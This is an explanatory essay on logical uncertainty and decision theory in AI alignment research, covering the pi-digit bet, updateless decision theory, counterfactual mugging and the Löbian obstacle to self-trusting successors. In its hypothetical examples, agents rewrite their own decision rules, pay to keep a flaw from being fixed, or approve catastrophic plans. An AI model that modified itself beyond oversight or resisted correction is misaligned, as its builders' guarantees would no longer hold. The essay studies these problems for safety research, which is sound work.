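# Why logical uncertainty matters for AI alignment

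## What logical uncertainty is and why standard probability theory excludes it

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A programmer who has read every line of a program but still cannot tell what it will print is logically uncertain. A chess player who can see the whole board but cannot tell who would win with best play is also logically uncertain. Some writers call this computational uncertainty, because enough computation would remove it.

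The statistician I. J. Good had noticed by 1950 that probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Since 2009, some AI safety researchers have argued that this gap matters for their field too, because a very capable AI would spend much of its time reasoning about computations it has not finished. Whether building safe AI requires a theory of such reasoning is disputed.

The usual illustration of logical uncertainty comes from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A ball goes into a box through one chute and may come out of either of two others. Inside the box is a Rube Goldberg machine, which does something simple through a long chain of ramps, levers and falling weights. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box will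 be unsure where the ball will come out, which is ordinary uncertainty about the world. If that person is then given the complete plans, they will know exactly how the machine works, but they may still have logical uncertainty about where the ball will come out, because the chain is too long to follow in their head.

Standard probability theory excludes logical uncertainty. A reasoner who obeys the theory and knows which machine is in a box must also know which of the machine's chutes a ball will take. Soares and Fallenstein call such a reasoner logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical consequence of any hypothesis it considers.

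Resolving empirical uncertainty takes observation, while logical uncertainty can be resolved by thought. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction*, thinking alone cannot reveal how an unseen coin landed, but it can settle what a known program outputs. A very old logical uncertainty ended in November 2026, without any new observation of the physical world, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude (Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Most practical situations involve both kinds of uncertainty. A general planning a campaign lacks facts about the enemy and also lacks the time to work out what the known facts imply.

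### Agents, probabilities and utilities

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, whether a person or a program. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and AI alignment is the work of building such systems. A system that did well in every test but then reasoned badly in a situation its designers never imagined would not be reliable enough to count as aligned.

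Decision theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. They describe its beliefs with probabilities. To find the expected utility of an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if it takes the action, and adds up the results. The textbook agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its prior is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing some evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the probabilities it should hold afterwards.

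### A bet on a distant digit of pi

Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is a 7, and nothing otherwise. What is it worth?

The longest calculation of pi, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), reached 314 trillion digits and took one server nearly 110 days. The digit on the ticket lies more than 10⁸⁵ times further out, so nobody is going to look it up. Most people who think about it for a minute will answer ten cents, because there are ten possible digits, each makes up about a tenth of those calculated so far, and no one knows a reason to favour any of them this far along. Even that reasoning relies on the conjecture that pi is normal, which implies that each digit has an equal share in the long run. Yuan (2016) noted in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that nobody had then proved it. Ten cents is still the sensible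 price, and a person who offered ninety with no argument to back it would seem foolish or dishonest.

If the buyer values the ticket at ten cents, the rest of decision theory applies without difficulty. Suppose utility is money and a seller asks five cents for the ticket. The buyer has a 10% chance of gaining 95 cents and a 90% chance of losing 5, so the expected gain is 0.10 × 95 − 0.90 × 5 = 5 cents, and buying is right.

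The laws of probability forbid the 10%, however. One of them is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, since B holds in every case where A does. Let φ be the claim that the digit is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then it is a theorem of arithmetic: a long enough calculation would prove it. Anything implies a theorem, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and a reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, which is to say certain. If φ is false, the same argument applies to "the digit is not a 7", and φ gets probability zero. A reasoner whose probabilities obey all the laws is called coherent, and a coherent reasoner must price the ticket at a dollar or at nothing. (A coin that landed heads escapes this argument, because no theorem of arithmetic required it to land that way.)

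If φ is false, letting the reasoner keep its 10% while leaving the other laws alone leads to absurd results. Adding a false statement of arithmetic to the true ones yields a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. So φ implies that 1 + 1 = 3, and also that the holder of the ticket will win a billion dollars. By the same law as before, each of those must then be at least 10% probable. The philosopher Ian Hacking, and others after him, proposed relaxing the law so that it applies only once the reasoner has proved the implication. This avoids the absurd results, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it gives the reasoner no guidance on what to believe before it has proved the implication, which is the only time it needs guidance.

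Arithmetic contains sentences that its usual axioms can neither prove nor refute, and a coherent reasoner may give those any probability within limits set by the other sentences. Oddly, standard probability theory therefore allows mathematical doubt only where no calculation from the axioms could resolve it.

The best-known defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the twentieth century. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person will accept and that must lose them money however things turn out. The argument is that anyone with incoherent probabilities is open to one, and our ten-cent pricer is. A bookmaker who knows the digit buys the ticket from the pricer at ten cents if the digit is a 7 and sells it to them at ten cents if it is not. Because the digit could not have been otherwise, the loss counts as certain. *A Formal Approach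 to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) takes up the philosopher Ellery Eells's reply that this makes the test implausibly strong. The bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the customer lacks, so the customer is safe only if they know every logical fact. No reasoner with a finite computer can know them all, so the fault seems to lie with the test rather than the price. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues went on to propose, keeps the betting test but restricts it to bookmakers with limited computing power and limited tolerance for risk.

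The statistician Leonard Savage described another problem in 1967, in a passage that Hacking placed at the start of his own discussion. Savage wrote that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to obey the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. With the five-cent ticket, a buyer who learned the digit first would buy only when it was a 7, for an expected gain of 0.10 × 95 = 9.5 cents. Without computing, the expected gain was 5 cents. The calculation is therefore worth 4.5 cents, and a buyer should skip it if the electricity costs more. But a coherent reasoner already assigns a probability of 0 or 1, so it would place no value on further thought about the digit. Real agents often have to decide whether to keep thinking, and the standard theory gives them no way to do so.

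### When the hypotheses are programs

The pi ticket may seem contrived, but the same trouble turns up in the ordinary business of learning from evidence. Bayes' rule is

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e),

where h is a hypothesis, e is the evidence and the upright bar means "given". P(h) is the prior. P(e | h), the likelihood, is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. For dice and urns anyone can write the likelihood down. When the hypothesis is a program, getting it may mean running the program.

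Suppose a machine prints a single 7. It either computed the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi or rolled a fair ten-sided die, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. The likelihood of a 7 is 1/10 if it rolled a die, and either 1 or 0 if it computed pi, depending on the digit. A coherent reasoner must therefore end up either about 91% confident that the machine computed pi (1 divided by 1.1) or certain that it rolled a die. Someone who cannot compute the digit would instead put the likelihood at 1/10 under both hypotheses and stay at even odds, which is surely the right response to a number they cannot check. If they later calculated that the digit is 7, they would move to 91% without observing the machine again.

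Working out what every hypothesis predicts becomes infeasible as the number of hypotheses grows. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, treats every program that could be generating its environment as a hypothesis. A program l bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ˡ, so shorter programs count for more, and AIXI then keeps the programs whose output matches what it has seen. This requires the output of every program, however long it takes to run, which no computer could provide. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI is uncomputable even though each environment it considers is computable, so the agent has to be more computationally powerful than the world it studies. They contrast it with an embedded agent, which is part of its world and smaller than it. An embedded agent cannot store even one complete and accurate model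 of that world, let alone run all the alternatives.

### What a theory could be

The omniscient reasoner is hard to use as an ideal for real reasoners to approximate, because they can't tell how close they are to it. The ideal price for the ticket is either a dollar or nothing, and a person who doesn't know which can't tell whether ten cents is closer than sixty. Ten cents does better on average over many distant digits, but taking that average requires a judgment the ideal doesn't supply about which unsolved questions are similar enough to group together.

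A "theory" of logical uncertainty can mean at least three things. One is a *standard* for judging beliefs about unfinished computations. A simple standard is calibration, which requires that about 30% of the claims a reasoner holds at 30% turn out true. Another standard requires a reasoner who knows that a program cannot output both 0 and 1 to give the two outputs probabilities that sum to no more than 1, even before running it.

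Finding an algorithm that meets the standard is a separate problem. In 2013, Hutter and several co-authors defined an attractive prior over mathematical sentences, and Sawin and Demski showed that no computable procedure could approximate it. For logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues give both a standard and a computable algorithm that satisfies it, though they describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

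We also need an *explanation* of why a given system's beliefs deserve trust. For alignment, this matters most, because a system might meet a good standard on every question its builders tried without their knowing how it would do on the rest. Soares and Fallenstein want to understand precisely what problem an AI is meant to solve and why that particular AI should be expected to solve it, though they accept that the second part must wait until the AI exists. They compare this to chess. No machine can build the full tree of possible moves, but the tree shows what a chess program's shortcuts approximate, and without it one could hardly justify confidence in any of them.

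### Why AI researchers want one, and why others do not

Four arguments support developing a theory of logical uncertainty. First, an agent that builds a more capable successor, or turns itself into one, cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, so it has to judge the design while logically uncertain about the results. Second, an agent's best choice can depend on mathematics it has not worked out, including what another copy of its own program will output. Third, an embedded agent has to predict its own later thoughts and actions, but it cannot run itself ahead of time to find out. Fourth, every agent must start with a prior over computations, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the outputs of programs before running them, and a bad prior could mislead it from then on.

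Sceptics reply that neural networks trained on data or reward will learn to handle logical uncertainty without any theory, much as mathematicians learned to bet sensibly on conjectures. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that application has often come before theory, but they claim that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people. The sceptics' reply is a much better answer to the demand for an algorithm than to the demand for an explanation. A network that estimates well has in effect found an algorithm, but it can do so without anyone knowing why it works or how long it will keep working.

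## 2009–2010: Decisions that turn on mathematics nobody has worked out

A program that plays a game against an exact copy of itself cannot determine what its opponent will do until it has chosen its own move. The unknown is a mathematical fact, the output of the program's own code. In 2009 several contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had just started, argued that decision theory goes wrong in such cases and that logical uncertainty is part of the reason.

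They had in mind the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. If both cooperate, they get $2 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a single round in which the players are identical deterministic programs and know they are identical.

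Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, scores an action by what it causes. Neither program can physically affect the other, so each treats its opponent as having some fixed probability p of cooperating. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is worth a dollar more whatever p is, so both programs defect and get $1 each, although they would have got $2 each if both had cooperated.

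According to Soares and Fallenstein, the mistake is to hold p fixed while varying the program's own move. The same code gives the same output, so one copy cannot cooperate while the other defects. Many decision theorists still accept causal decision theory's conclusion that the program should defect, since defecting does better than cooperating against any given move. But someone writing a program that will meet its own copy should clearly make it cooperate.

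The copy doesn't have to be perfect. If the opponent makes the same move 90% of the time, cooperating earns 0.9 × 2 = $1.80 on average and defecting earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = $1.20. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the moves match more than 75% of the time.

### Supposing that a program does what it does not do

To choose between cooperating and defecting, the program has to compare what would follow from each output, although its code will produce only one of them. The comparison therefore involves a logical counterfactual, which is a statement of what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it does not give. A logical counterfactual describes a world that contradicts arithmetic, unlike an ordinary counterfactual about a coin landing the other way, which describes a world that could have existed.

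Ordinary implication can't supply the answer because, as with the pi ticket, a false statement of arithmetic implies everything. Conditional probability also fails if the reasoner is logically omniscient, because such a reasoner gives the unchosen output probability zero, and probabilities conditional on such an event are undefined.

A reasoner who is unsure of its own output can at least calculate conditional probabilities. Under evidential decision theory, the main rival to the causal theory, an agent picks the action that would be the best news. This works in the copy case, because my cooperating is evidence that my copy cooperates too. But Soares and Fallenstein show that it fails in a case of blackmail. A trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor learns whether the scandal is coming, and sends a letter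 asking for $100 million only if either no scandal is coming and the program will pay, or a scandal is coming and the program will refuse. An evidential agent that receives the letter pays because paying would mean there was no scandal, even though the payment does nothing to prevent one. The policy of paying costs about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for the policy of refusing.

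Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, tried to repair the causal theory by putting logical uncertainty into its diagrams. Suppose one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both working out 123 × 456. Someone who knows the exact physical state of both but hasn't done the multiplication doesn't know what either will display. If they learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, they will conclude that the Venus one does too. But in a standard causal graph, once you know all the causes of two events, neither should tell you anything more about the other. Yudkowsky therefore added a node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display.

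His timeless decision theory treats an agent's decision as a node of this kind. The agent chooses as though it were setting the output of the abstract computation it runs, everywhere that computation runs. Against a copy of itself, it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and it cooperates.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had no general method for drawing such graphs when one computation depends on another or only partly resembles it. Soares and Fallenstein later asked in their research agenda what should count as a copy, since the opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language or do the same thing only 98% of the time.

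### Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

Six days before Yudkowsky's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai had posted his own design in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. Dai treats the physical world as a program that calls S at some point. Choosing Y determines how that program runs from there, and how any other program runs that contains S or something logically equivalent to it.

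The agent may not know which program its world is, so it keeps a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on. Each would have some execution history, E₁, E₂ and so on, and a utility function U scores the histories together. S returns whichever Y maximises

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …),

where the sum runs over all combinations of histories, and P_Y is the probability of a combination if S answers X with Y.

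The hard part is P_Y, because the agent is logically uncertain about how the programs on its list will run. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would provide the probabilities but left open how it could work. He also described expected utility as a placeholder until someone found the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

This rule became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT, because it contains no Bayesian update. The input tells the agent which question it is answering, but the agent doesn't strike programs off the list because of what it has seen. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the rule more compactly as

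π\*(o) = argmaxₐ Eₚ(u | π\*(o) = a).

In words, the agent's response to an observation o is the action a that gives the highest expected utility u under its prior p, where p has not been updated on o. (In 2010 Dai changed the rule to choose all the responses together, which matters for the proofs of 2025.)

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, had already devised the case that best separates updateless agents from ordinary ones. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an honest and flawless predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. With the stakes Demski and colleagues use, Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays $100, but only to someone who would have handed over the $10 on heads.

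Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Anyone who could sign a binding contract to pay at that point should do so. But Omega appears only after the toss, says the coin landed heads, and asks for the $10. Causal and evidential agents both refuse, because once they update on heads, they have no chance of getting the $100 and paying would only lose them $10.

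An updateless agent pays without needing a contract, because its list still includes the tails world, where Omega's prediction depends on how the agent's algorithm responds to "heads". The prior gives that world half the weight, so the agent calculates the same $45 as it would have before the toss.

Readers of Nesov's post objected that some other predictor might just as easily reward people who refuse. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to meeting a predictor that gives $100 to refusers, and 1 − q to meeting Omega. Paying is then worth 45(1 − q) and refusing is worth 100q, so paying is better only if q is below about 31%. Nesov replied that one commits to paying only in the exact situation described. That helps only if the prior makes Omega more likely than its opposite, so two updateless agents with different priors could disagree about whether to pay even after meeting the same Omega.

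### A digit of pi in place of the coin

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega asks for $10 if the digit is even. If it is odd, Omega pays $100 to anyone who would have paid the $10 had it been even.

An agent that hasn't calculated the digit will give each parity a probability of one half, for the same reasons that made ten cents a sensible price for the pi ticket. A policy of paying is worth $45, as before, and the agent would commit its later self to that policy if it could. It then calculates the digit and gets 8. The probability of an odd digit drops to zero, and paying is now worth −$10. To pay anyway, the agent has to evaluate its policy using the probabilities it held before the calculation, even though it now remembers the answer.

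Standard probability theory provides those earlier probabilities for a coin. The prior gives heads and tails a half each, observing heads changes them to 1 and 0, and an updateless agent keeps using the prior. The theory provides no such prior for the digit, because a coherent reasoner gives "the digit is even" a probability of 1 before it has observed or calculated anything. The policy of paying was therefore worth −$10 from the start. An updateless agent with a coherent prior would pay on the coin and refuse on the digit, although the two gambles look the same to a designer who hasn't done the calculation.

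To treat them alike, the agent needs a prior over computations that doesn't include the digit's value, and it must keep that prior even as it calculates. How much mathematical knowledge the prior should include became a research question after 2016. The agent can still act on its calculations in some decisions. Slepnev (2013), in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, suggests that an agent should pay in the mugging but work out the digit if someone offers a straight bet on it. Both choices follow from the same prior. In an even-money bet of $10, calculating first wins $10 whichever the parity, while guessing wins nothing on average. In the mugging, a policy of calculating and then refusing if the digit is even saves $10 when it is even but forfeits $100 when it is odd.

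Omega also has a problem if the digit is odd. It must find out what the agent would have done had the digit been even, but a faithful simulation of the agent will calculate the digit and find that it is odd. Nesov has Omega edit the agent's code, replacing the parity test with the opposite answer, and run the result. A reader asked how this could work if Omega had to suppose that 1 is even, and argued that the outcome would depend on how Omega chose to edit the code. Nesov replied that a fact as basic as the parity of 1 affects far more of what an agent knows, so the edit is harder to make, but he saw no difference in principle.

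In the same discussion, Dai suggested that the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the altered copy. When its calculation returns "even", either the digit is even or Omega has tampered with the code, so the agent should act as though it doesn't know. This replaces an impossible world with a possible one in which the agent is mistaken about its own program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar approach, using agents that are uncertain which program they are part of and which policy they are running. The paper's justification is that logical counterfactuals still have no precise mathematical definition.

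### Should an agent that knows the digit pay?

An agent that has worked out the digit has an obvious reason to refuse, since nobody will ever pay it the $100. It also can't reason that the digit might have turned out differently. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev (2012) asks whether an agent should still care about worlds where 2 + 2 = 5 after calculating that 2 + 2 = 4.

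To argue that it may have to, he considers an AI that is about to write a successor program. Suppose that Omega will play the game with the successor, and that the winnings go to the AI. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to. For this game, the AI has to decide only whether the successor pays when asked. With our stakes, making it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. An AI that bets on unknown digits at all will accept, and will write a successor that pays even when the digit is as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2. If the AI would refuse in its successor's place, it wants its successor to follow a different rule from its own.

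*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) shows how much an agent could lose this way. An agent that values only paperclips learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd, checks the calculation, and finds itself in control of a universe that can yield 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had the digit been even, an agent that values only staples would have controlled a universe that could yield 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Before either knew the digit, both would have agreed to hand over control, since a 50% chance of 10²⁰ is better than a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. If the paperclip agent honours that deal now, it gives up all 10¹⁰ paperclips for the sake of 10²⁰ that could never have existed, because the digit is odd.

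The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz denies that a choice is rational just because it would have been good to commit to it in advance. He accepts that someone who can bind themselves in advance should do so in Newcomb's problem, a related puzzle about a predictor. But he argues that binding turns the later self into an automaton, so it doesn't show what a later self who is still free to choose should do. Updateless theorists answer that a person who wants to be the sort who pays must pay when the time comes. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a compromise that keeps their recommendations but treats them as cooperation with one's past self, outside decision theory proper.

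Much of this dispute comes from asking two different questions, which one participant in the discussion under Slepnev's post separated: what kind of AI to write, and what decision theory to follow oneself. A designer who doesn't know the digit has a straightforward reason to build an agent that pays, and Schwarz's objection doesn't apply to that reason. It is much less clear that an agent that already knows the digit, and wasn't built to pay, has any reason to pay. Even the designer's case is awkward, because a designer who had calculated one more digit would have built a different agent.

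### Why this seemed to matter for AI

No one expects to meet Omega, but AI systems could face similar problems because software is easy to copy and people who can read an agent's code may predict it quite well. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can tell with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. In their research agenda, they warn that causal reasoning seems powerful enough to support a smarter-than-human system, which could then act badly in such cases even if it were otherwise aligned.

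An agent may also want to replace a decision rule that serves it badly. If a causal agent learns that someone is about to copy it and make it play a game against the copy, it expects $1 if it stays as it is and $2 if it rewrites itself to cooperate, so it rewrites itself. LessWrong's reference entry on updateless decision theory calls such self-modification inherently risky. What the agent's builders had established about the old rule might not hold for the new one.

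Soares and Fallenstein argue that even a clever causal agent would correct only part of its own decision theory. Once a copy of it exists, the agent regards the copy's choices as independent of its own and sees no gain in rewriting itself, although both would make the same change. They illustrate the remaining flaw with a blackmailer who has a computer virus. The virus will cost both the blackmailer and the AI $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The blackmailer will release it only if confident that the AI will pay, so an AI that would refuse is safe.

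Now suppose the blackmailer already has the AI's original code, and the AI still has time to rewrite itself to refuse. A causal agent reasons that nothing it does now can change a prediction based on the old code, and that if the virus comes, refusing will cost $50 million more than paying. It leaves itself unchanged, and the blackmailer, who can predict this from the code, releases the virus. If the agent is certain that its simulated copy would also turn down the rewrite, it would even pay $49 million to avoid having the flaw fixed.

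## 2012–2015: Trusting a successor too capable to predict

Between 2012 and 2015, MIRI researchers treated how an AI should judge its own successors as a central alignment problem, and it became one of their main reasons for wanting a theory of logical uncertainty.

In their research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein suggest that people may never design a superintelligence directly. They may instead build a generally intelligent system that improves itself or creates something better, and the outcome will depend on how well that first system reasons about the changes it makes. Some programs are much easier to reason about than others. Existing techniques could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an AI general running a whole war would invent strategies its builders had never considered.

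The textbook way to evaluate a plan with many stages is backward induction. The planner works out the best action in every possible situation at the last stage, then does the same for the stage before, and so on back to the present. An agent that could do this for its successor would already know everything the successor would do, so the successor would be no smarter than the agent. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff concluded that an agent must reason abstractly about a more capable successor, because it cannot work out the successor's actions in advance. They called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict machines smarter than themselves.

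The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could not predict its moves, since doing so would have required them to be world-class players themselves. But they knew from its code that it would choose moves aimed at winning. It was hard to say exactly what makes this kind of abstract reasoning reliable, so MIRI's researchers began with mathematical proof, the only kind they could define precisely.

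### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

A formal theory consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further sentences from them. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a simple program can check it. Peano arithmetic is the usual theory of the whole numbers. ZFC, a theory of sets, is much stronger and suffices for almost all of mathematics. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true.

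Numbers can encode strings of symbols, including proofs, so some sentences of arithmetic are about which proofs exist. Let T be a consistent theory at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, and write □φ for the sentence "T proves φ". Anyone who relies on T presumably believes that □φ implies φ for every φ, but T cannot prove all of these implications. When φ is "0 = 1", the implication is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that T cannot prove its own consistency.

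In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved something more general: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives a short proof, which starts from a self-referential sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Theories of this strength always contain such a sentence. In outline:

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. T also proves □ψ, since it can verify its own proofs. So T proves φ.
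2. T can carry out the reasoning of step 1 itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 2, this gives □ψ → φ.
4. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. By step 1, T proves φ.

T can therefore prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T already proves φ, which makes the guarantee redundant.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of agents very like themselves. They called this "tiling" because it creates a repeating pattern. Löb's theorem makes tiling difficult, and the reason is easiest to see in a design from *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014).

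Their agent contains a clever program, the suggester, that nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action, together with a proof in T that the action has at least as much expected utility as a default such as doing nothing. A simple verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action; otherwise it takes the default. Anyone who believes that T is sound can conclude that this agent will never do worse than the default in expectation, whatever the suggester proposes.

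Now suppose the agent considers replacing itself with a successor that has a better suggester and the same verifier. Let φ(a) be the sentence "action a is at least as good as the default". By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take either the default or some action a for which T proves φ(a). To approve the successor, the agent must infer φ(a) from "T proves φ(a)". If it knew which action the successor would choose, it could look for a proof of φ(a) now. By the Vingean principle, it doesn't know this, so it needs T to prove □φ(a) → φ(a) for every action the successor might take.

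Verification fails whether or not T proves all of these implications, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. If T proves them, then by Löb's theorem it also proves φ(a) for every a. Every action open to the successor, however catastrophic, is then provably at least as good as doing nothing, so the verifier will approve anything. (A theory that proved □φ → φ for every sentence φ would prove every sentence, and so be inconsistent.) If T does not prove the implications, the agent cannot use this argument to approve the successor, even though the same argument persuaded its designers to build it.

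An agent that leaves its code unchanged still has this problem, because its future self is also a successor that uses T. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, points out that most proof-based agents with a strong safety requirement would want to destroy themselves, since they cannot prove that they will be safe later.

The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a well-known earlier design that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares observe that a Gödel machine cannot prove that a new machine using the same theory would be consistent. It cannot prove that its current theory is consistent either. If that theory were inconsistent, its current verifier could accept any plan, including the best possible one. Because the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite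 is strictly better than staying as it is.

### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky showed in 2013 what can go wrong if the agent is given the trust it lacks by some other route. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. If it trusts that later self, it concludes that the button will get pressed in either case, so it can safely wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never presses the button.

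An agent that uses ZFC does not have this problem. It cannot prove that its later self will press the button, so it does so itself at once. As Fallenstein and Soares put it, the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Any solution to the obstacle has to let the agent trust its successors enough to build them, but not so much that it leaves everything to them.

Fallenstein and Soares also argue that the paradox matters beyond formal logic, because the agent only has to trust its successor's judgment enough, whatever that judgment is based on. But the example depends on the agent being indifferent to delay. If pressing the button lost 1% of its value with each step of waiting, waiting would be worth at most 0.99, compared with 1 for pressing now, so the agent would press it now.

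### Partial escapes and what they cost

A theory can prove that a weaker theory is sound, so the simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with added axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and has no weaker theory in the sequence to give a successor. Starting at a higher level only postpones this, even if the level is transfinite, because every descending chain of levels is finite. The agent also loses mathematical strength with every rewrite, even though the rewrites are meant to improve it.

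If the chain runs upwards instead, with T₀ proving that T₁'s theorems are true, T₁ proving the same of T₂, and so on forever, the obvious version is inconsistent. Its theories are identical except for their numbering, so T₀ can prove that adding one to each index turns any of its own proofs into a T₁ proof. T₀ therefore also proves that its own theorems are true, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

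Herreshoff blocked the renumbering by having Tₙ accept the proofs of Tₙ₊₁ only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. A theory such as Peano arithmetic can check this condition for any particular n but cannot prove it for all n at once, so it cannot complete the argument that led to inconsistency. A strange side effect is that T₀ proves that some n fails the condition, and hence that set theory is inconsistent. The agent also has to move to a new theory at every step. According to *Vingean Reflection*, agents built on this "waterfall" procrastinate too.

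Benya Fallenstein then found an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves that the next can be trusted, but only on sentences claiming that some checkable property holds at every time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". "The button gets pressed eventually" is not of this form, so a successor's proof of it does not justify the agent in waiting. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent that cares progressively less about later times can still put its comparison of two plans into the required form. The weight of everything after time t shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the agent can restate a claim about two infinite sums as an infinite list of claims about finite ones, each of which a computer could check.

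Parametric polymorphism, another of Fallenstein's ideas, lets parent and successor use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ for a whole number whose value no axiom determines. If κ is greater than 0, a new axiom lets the agent go from "φ is provable" to φ with every κ replaced by κ − 1. If a successor proves its plan safe for κ steps, the parent can therefore conclude that the plan is safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the step the parent is about to take brings the total back to κ.

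When κ is 0, the axiom has no effect, so it is true, and by induction it is also true for every larger whole number. Löb's theorem causes no problem, because the theory cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. For the same reason, the agent does not procrastinate. If its goal is to have the button pressed within κ steps, its plan has to work even when κ is 0 and no later steps remain. However, the agent trusts itself on only some of its goals, and it is hard to see what κ could mean to a real agent.

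Even an agent that trusts its successors may be unable to use its own notes. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem, writes the theorem in a notebook because its memory is full, and reads it a week later. The agent knows that it must have had a proof, but it cannot conclude that the theorem is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed that an agent act on a proof that φ is provable, or a proof that it is provable that φ is provable, as it would on a proof of φ. This solves the notebook problem but not the problem of successors, because the parent agent cannot tell how many layers of "provable" a successor's reasoning will add.

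### Replacing proof with probability

A real agent would mostly hold probabilities, so one question was whether self-trust is easier for an agent that is never quite certain. In March 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász circulated a draft on this. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in a theorem by Alfred Tarski. Tarski had shown that a consistent theory of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the sentence "this sentence is not true". Christiano's idea was that a theory might still be able to describe its own probabilities.

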